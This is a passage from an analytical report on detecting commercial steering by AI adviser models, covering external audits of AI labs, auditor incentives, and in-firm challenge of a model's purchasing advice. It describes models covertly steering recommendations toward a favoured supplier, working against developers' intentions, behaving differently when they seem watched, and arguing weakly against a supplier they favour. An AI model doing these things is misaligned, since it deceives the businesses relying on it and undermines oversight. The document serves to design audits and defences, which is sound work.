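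METR would also have to decide to look for this kind of steering, and its published work has concentrated on other dangers. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The Anthropic report considers eight ways that a model could cause serious harm, including by sabotaging decisions within major governments and research at other AI developers, but not by sabotaging advice to ordinary businesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

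### Publication without the evidence

A separate METR project at Anthropic shows how redactions can affect a finding. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

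METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers speed up.

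METR has nevertheless published criticism of the company that gave it access. It found that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After an earlier review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report in line with METR's updated comments.

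Redaction would damage a finding about steering more than a warning about the pace of AI development, which is useful to a government even without the underlying data. A purchasing manager who learns only that an adviser "shows a commercial preference" cannot correct for it without knowing which supplier the adviser favours, how strongly, and which dates and versions are affected. A provider could plausibly call the wording of a hidden instruction proprietary, so the audit agreement should exempt at least these facts from redaction.

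### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations on narrower terms. Under the published scope, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use. Depending on what each assessment needs, these can include saved versions of models from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

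Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers' intentions, whether such behaviour has appeared in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and has preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

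None of these descriptions mentions advice to business customers. Apollo's assessment might detect a model that steered purchases to serve an aim of its own, but it would not catch steering that OpenAI wanted, because Apollo measures the model against its developer's intentions. METR could find a bias that arose in the training run it examines, but only if its tests included supplier choices.

OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule on employee conversations matters for deliberate steering because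 the first sign of it could easily be a remark from an engineer.

Several safety researchers objected. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that the scopes were very narrow, only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

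OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. The published terms seem to support that judgment.

### What the law adds

Both companies can change or end these programmes, so a legal duty would give evaluators a more secure position. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, it appears to target catastrophic risk, so its audits would probably not cover supplier recommendations.

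Two California bills from 2025 deal mainly with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, and would give certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injury and property damage. The risks it listed included "malign persuasion". That is closer to steering than anything in SB 53, but the phrase would be hard to apply to a model that slightly favors one sound supplier over another. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and bar them from taking a job with a company they had audited in the previous 12 months. This could make an audit of purchasing advice more independent, but the bill would not require anyone to commission one.

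Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Anthropic describes a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. A company could treat a test for commercial bias as one of those controls, but neither description appears to require it.

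Federal law could also weaken the state rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. The bill would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules, and it is unclear how much of a state's audit requirement would remain.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire an outside auditor each year, and each chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different system on about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to those factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a separate team repeat some of the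 measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported many factories as just inside the legal limit. They reported only 7% of factories as over the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut the most. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

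The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some of these changes would probably carry over to AI audits better than others.

Central payment should carry over best. A public body could charge every large provider a levy and pay the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues require something similar from level 3 upward, where the money must come from someone other than the audited company.

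Re-checking can also work, at least for tests that produce a number. A second team could repeat the 2,000-question comparison for about $29 at the token prices used earlier. The team should repeat every audit rather than a random sample, because random checks deter an auditor with many clients much more than an auditor with one. If a regulator re-checked one audit in five, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance of facing at least one check. An auditor with a single AI company as a client, who falsified one report, would have only a 20% chance. Interviews and judgments about a company's culture are much harder to repeat.

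Random assignment would work worst. Pollution auditors were largely interchangeable, and there were hundreds of factories to share among them. Anthropic and OpenAI name only six evaluators between them in their programmes, and these have different specialties. Random assignment could send SecureBio's biologists to test purchasing advice, which would be pointless. Some companies also want to stop an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would shrink the pool further and make it harder for one team to compare two providers and discover that both favour supplier A.

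An AI evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if the company doesn't pay it, because it depends on the company for access. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not change that. METR takes no payment from the companies and has published findings they may not have liked, so outright false reports are probably not the main worry. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

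Embedding auditors in an AI company could strengthen their ties to it. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, calls the practice "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners answer to a regulator, and the bank can't remove them. Rotating embedded staff and giving auditors a legal right of access that the company cannot revoke would each reduce the risk of capture.

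### Cost, skills and borrowed tools

If a $1 million audit covered only the running example, it would cost $2,500 for each of the 400 contracts that steering moved. But one model advises firms in many markets. If it served 500 markets like this one, the audit would cost $5 per steered contract, or $20 a year for each customer. Checking 20 suppliers by replay costs a little over $1,000 per update, so nearly all of the money would go on people and secure access. A test for steering would therefore add little to the cost of an audit that was already taking place.

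Suitable auditors are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it has no expert in. Finding steering would also require people who understand procurement and can tell a biased recommendation from a sensible one. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. A small team could still run a narrow test for commercial bias, but it would have to leave other work undone.

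Auditors also rely on the companies' own products. METR's *Featured Research* page states that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, and METR used its free Anthropic tokens mostly to analyse data. A company can withdraw free tokens, though a central fund could easily buy tokens instead.

The effect on measurement is harder to remove. If an auditor used Claude to classify Claude's purchasing recommendations, the classifications could have the same bias as the recommendations. The auditor could test for this with invented records whose correct classifications are known. If Claude misread 6% of the records, and those errors added two percentage points to A's share, about 1,200 test records would be enough to reveal the bias.

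When auditors work on the company's computers, the company may also be able to watch them. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors need an environment where the company can't observe or influence their tests, so that it can't train its models to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce found models slightly more cautious on average with people they took for AI lab employees, and an embedded evaluator could easily look like one.

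## Challenging the model's advice inside the firm

A firm can question a model's advice without the provider's permission. Effective challenge is critical review of a model by people with the competence, independence and standing to change the decision. In the running example, someone at each of the 100 firms would look for reasons to doubt a recommendation for supplier A and have the power to stop the contract.

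### The steps of a challenge

The purchasing manager first reads both offers and records a choice, with a sentence explaining it, before opening the model's recommendation. Without that record, managers can't easily tell afterwards what they would have chosen alone. Committing first may also weaken the steering. Suppose managers' own choices are neutral and, when the model disagrees, they switch to its choice in a share w of cases. The lean in the contracts is then

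w × δ

A keeps all 400 of its extra contracts if managers always switch, 200 if they switch half the time, and 100 if they switch a quarter of the time. But in a close choice, managers have little reason to insist on their first view, so they may switch almost every time (w near 1).

For contracts above a set value, a colleague then argues against the recommendation, looking for facts that the model lacked or misread, such as a penalty clause or a supplier's unpaid debts. The colleague should do this whichever supplier the model recommends, because challenging only supplier A's contracts would bias the firm against A.

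Next, the manager writes down why the firm is accepting or rejecting the advice. If a firm asks for reasons only when staff reject it, agreeing is easier. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much. The written reason should refer to the offers themselves, or managers may paste in the model's explanation.

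The firm then logs the manager's first choice, the recommendation, the final choice and how the contract turned out. It can use this log to detect large problems fairly quickly, but small ones only very slowly. Detecting a fall in late deliveries from 6% to 4% takes 1,860 deliveries, as calculated for the pooled audit, so a firm that overrides 20 recommendations a year would need 93 years to collect enough.

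Someone outside the purchasing team occasionally replaces one of the model's recommendations with a bad one and records whether anyone objects. That person must be able to stop the order if nobody objects.

### Measuring the reviewers with planted errors

Airports already test their staff this way. Software adds a weapon's image to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener stops the bag. A firm could plant recommendations for a supplier that misses a stated requirement. If reviewers caught 14 out of 20, the firm's best estimate of the catch rate would be 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. Catching 70 out of 100 would narrow that range to 60–79%.

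But planting many errors makes the test less realistic. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in pictures that resembled baggage scans missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. So a firm that plants errors in a large share of its cases will probably overestimate how well its reviewers perform on an ordinary day. A firm with 200 close choices and 800 clear ones a year could plant ten errors a year, about one in a hundred, and combine several years of results.

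Planting an error also requires knowing the right answer, and a close choice between two sound suppliers doesn't have one. The test therefore measures only how well reviewers catch blunders. Reviewers who stop 95% of planted blunders might still approve every contract the model has steered.

### From SR 11-7 to the guidance of 2026

American bank supervisors developed the idea of effective challenge further than anyone else. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Under the guidance, this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they work separately from the people who built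 the model and when the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. Competence means technical skill, and influence means enough authority to make others act on the findings.

The guidance was not a law, but examiners could criticise banks that fell short of it. It didn't guarantee that banks would review their models well. In early 2012 JPMorgan's investment office adopted a new model that roughly halved its reported risk. One spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look calmer than they were. The bank's own investigation found that its reviewers may have overlooked flaws because the investment office was pressing them to finish. The office lost more than $6 billion that year, for several reasons besides the model. The reviewers had the technical skill to find the error, but apparently they weren't independent enough of the people who wanted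 the model approved.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps the principle of effective challenge, which should come from people with expertise, independence, and the standing to effect change. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

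The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote, calling these systems new and quick to change. Banks must decide what controls such systems need. The best-developed official account of effective challenge therefore doesn't cover adviser models like the one in the running example. The guidance does ask banks to consider risks that arise when several of their models share data or assumptions, but a bank reviewing its own models would not learn that 99 other firms use the same adviser model.

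On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a separate framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after an executive order. Someone must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system does, and simply clicking a button to approve it may not count as real oversight, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The OCC (2026) used AI to help prepare the document and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

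Examiners can use the framework's four risk tiers, which are based on factors such as how serious and reversible a decision is and how independently the system acts. Purchasing advice would probably fall in a low tier, since each contract is small and a manager approves it. Each rating covers one use at one bank, so the 400 contracts across the market would not raise it.

Three American regulators are asking banks how they approve the actions of AI agents and whether people stay involved in key decisions, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. A manufacturer that buys parts on a model's advice has no regulator to ask it such questions.

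### What people do with a model's advice

Experiments on business decisions suggest that people often accept wrong advice from a model, even when they are skilled and have the facts in front of them. In the best-known study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and colleagues tested 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 2023. One task asked which of a company's brands its chief executive should invest in. The spreadsheet pointed to one answer, but interview notes showed that another was right. Consultants without AI were right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also got a short training in using it. BCG puts the overall drop in performance at 23%.

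GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would probably solve that case. The result still matters because it measures how consultants handled a plausible wrong answer when the evidence against it was in their own files. The training taught consultants to use the tool well, so the result doesn't show that training people to challenge its advice would fail.

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders tested more than 300 managers and executives. Each looked at Nvidia's recent share price and predicted what it would be a month later. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone forecast again. On average, the ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by about five dollars and the discussion group lowered its own by about two. The ChatGPT group also became more overconfident, and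 its forecasts turned out worse.

Everyone in that experiment committed to an answer first, so committing doesn't stop advice from influencing people. The study can't show whether committing first helped, because no group skipped that step. All the forecasts were also for one share, and in a month of steep rises, optimistic forecasters would have seemed skilled.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) directly tested the effect of making people choose before they see an AI's advice, though not in a business setting. It asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Taken together, people in these three groups were less likely to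 follow wrong suggestions than people who saw explanations at once, but they still followed some. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a firm that lets staff choose their own software would tend to lose this protection.

More recent work suggests that rewards are not enough either. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people across three experiments and secretly controlled whether the AI assistant was right. In the first experiment, access to a correct assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points over working alone, and access to a faulty one lowered it by 15. Paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right did not remove the effect. Each puzzle had one right answer that a careful person could check. Purchasing managers usually have less to check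 against, so they may rely on a model more.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Researchers studied the second step, having someone argue against a proposal, long before firms had AI advisers. A devil's advocate is assigned to do this whatever they really think. Charles Schwenk reviewed the experiments in 1990 and, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that past research favoured both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which two sides argue for plans built on opposite assumptions, over relying on an unchallenged expert. An adviser model is fairly similar to such an expert.

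In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied groups of fast-rising middle managers in strategic planning as they worked on business problems. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that sought consensus. With practice, the groups also took less time.

Charlan Nemeth's experiments give less support to assigned dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than any of them. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the position they already held. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins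 calls the research on devil's advocates mixed.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Schwenk's review mostly compares an assigned challenger with no challenger, while Nemeth compares an assigned challenger with a sincere one. Both could be right if an assigned challenger is better than none and a sincere one is better still. The finding that devil's advocates can harden opinions is harder to reconcile with Schwenk's, and may depend on whether listeners think the challenger is only playing a part. None of these experiments tested advice from an AI model.

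Other results that De Dreu and Weingart cite also favour real disagreement. Teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion began, and members whose recommendations were uncorrelated contributed more than members who tended to agree. The benefit disappeared quickly when the conflict became intense.

A firm can find a sincere challenger by having two colleagues record their own choices before they see the model's advice. If either prefers the supplier the model did not recommend, that person can argue for it. In close cases, if each colleague were equally likely to choose either supplier and chose independently, at least one would disagree with the model 75% of the time. The real figure would be lower because colleagues at one firm share habits and information. When both agree with the model, the firm would have to assign a challenger.

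### Why good reviewers can approve every steered contract

A reviewer at one firm sees 104 recommendations for supplier A, of which about 100 would have gone to A anyway. The other four look the same and are just as easy to defend. Even a reviewer who knew the model had altered exactly four would have only a 1 in 26 chance of finding one by checking a recommendation at random.

Challengers could still reduce the lean by overturning close recommendations more or less at random. If they overturn a share x of all close recommendations, whichever supplier the model chose, the lean that remains is

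δ(1 − 2x)

With x at 10%, A's gain falls from two points to 1.6, or from 400 contracts to 320. The market's challengers have to overturn 2,000 recommendations to do this, which is 25 for each contract they take back from A. They have only mixed some random choices into the model's advice, without detecting anything wrong with it.

Large or odd errors are easier to notice. If the model recommends a supplier that has gone bankrupt, one careful reader can catch it. A 15-point lean gives A 30 extra contracts at each firm every year, enough for a manager to ask why the same name keeps coming up. The earlier conditional shift, in which the model recommends A in 70% of one tenth of the close choices, falls in between. A reviewer who happened to examine those 20 choices separately would expect to find 14 for A. A neutral adviser would recommend A at least that often in about one year in 17. That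 would justify a closer look, but a reviewer who checked 20 kinds of contract would expect about one such result by chance.

Staff also need a reason to object. The players in the laboratory market gained from their biased advice and kept trusting it. Similarly, a manager whose contracts go well has no reason to complain about a steered adviser, and A's rivals are not in the meeting to object.

### Comparing notes between firms

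The managers' first choices become much more useful when firms combine them. Each choice records which supplier a manager preferred before seeing the model's advice, so it provides a comparison that doesn't depend on an earlier model version. This comparison could reveal a bias the model has had since launch, which a change log cannot do.

If the model disagrees with managers in 30% of close choices, detecting a two-point difference would take about 5,900 decisions, according to the formula for paired replay. One firm would need 29 years to reach that number, while 30 firms together could reach it in one year.

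The firms don't have to share their numbers. Each could report once a year whether the model recommended A more often than its managers did before they saw the model's advice. If the model and managers are equally neutral, about 47 of the 100 firms will say yes, 47 will say no, and the rest will report a tie. If the model leans two points toward A, about 67 will say yes and 28 will say no, a gap that chance would almost never produce. If lasting differences between firms triple the variance, as in the first section, the expected split narrows to about 60 against 37, and the firms would detect the lean about two times in three.

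A clear result would show only that the model rates A higher than the managers do. The managers may be prejudiced against A, or the model's rating may reflect information they lack. Finding out which would require the delivery records and replayed questions of a pooled audit. The poll covers one supplier at a time, and asking about many would require the usual correction for false alarms. But the poll is inexpensive and reveals very little about any firm's purchases.

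### Time, and good advice rejected

Suppose a manager spends an extra 15 minutes on each of 200 close choices to form a view without the model, and a colleague spends an hour arguing against each of the 20 largest. This takes the firm 70 working hours a year. Across the market, it takes 17.5 hours for every contract that the steering moved, compared with ten for the pooled audit described earlier. Even if the firm never finds any steering, a manager who has read the offers will also catch ordinary mistakes.

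The other drawback is that challengers sometimes reject good advice, and this problem grows as models improve. Suppose that in the 800 choices a year where one supplier is clearly better, challengers correct 60% of the model's mistakes but also overturn 5% of its correct recommendations.

| Share of the model's recommendations that are right | Mistakes corrected | Good advice rejected | Net change in right decisions |
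|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 36 | +12 |
| 95% | 24 | 38 | −14 |
| 97.5% | 12 | 39 | −27 |

When a model improves, challengers have fewer mistakes to correct and more good advice that they might wrongly reject. The best remedy is to let them overturn a recommendation only when they can point to a fact that the model missed and that somebody else can check. If this rule cut wrongful rejections to 1% without lowering the share of mistakes corrected, challenge would help in all three rows of the table. However, challengers following the rule could not stop any of the steered contracts, because there is no such fact to find in a close choice between two sound suppliers. A firm has to choose between protecting good advice and disrupting a possible bias toward one supplier, and most would sensibly protect the advice.

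### How a challenge process decays

The most common failure is probably routine sign-off. A manager with 40 contracts waiting opens the recommendation, records a matching "first" choice and clicks approve. The file then contains everything the rule requires, but the manager hasn't made an independent choice. Software can withhold the recommendation until the manager has saved a choice, and the firm can plant errors in recommendations to test whether managers read them. The firm can also compare managers' choices in the log. If most managers' first choices match the model's in about 70% of close cases and one manager's match in 98%, that manager is probably looking at the advice first.

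A colleague who is supposed to challenge the model's advice may be short of time, ask the model itself for the arguments against supplier A, and read them out. The model may make a weaker case against a supplier it favours, and the listeners will think they have heard both sides. If managers also get their own first choices from the model, those choices will match its advice and the poll of 100 firms will find no difference. A second model of a different lineage would be a better source of objections, within the limits on ensembles described earlier. A firm can also have managers make a sample of choices from printed offers in a meeting, and compare these with the choices they record at their desks.

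Over several years, staff may lose the skill they need to challenge the model's advice. Good evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without the AI found these growths in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. It also covered only a few months and measured a visual skill. The skill of judging suppliers may fade more slowly, or managers who start their careers with an adviser model may never acquire it.

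Firms can maintain the skill by selecting one close choice in ten at random and making it without any model. Managers would lose the advice only on close choices, where it matters least. With 20 unaided decisions a year at each firm, A's gain would also fall from 400 contracts to 360. The 100 firms would make 2,000 unaided decisions a year, and comparing them with the 18,000 aided ones would reveal a two-point lean in about 2.7 years. The comparison works only if managers actually make the unaided decisions without a model.
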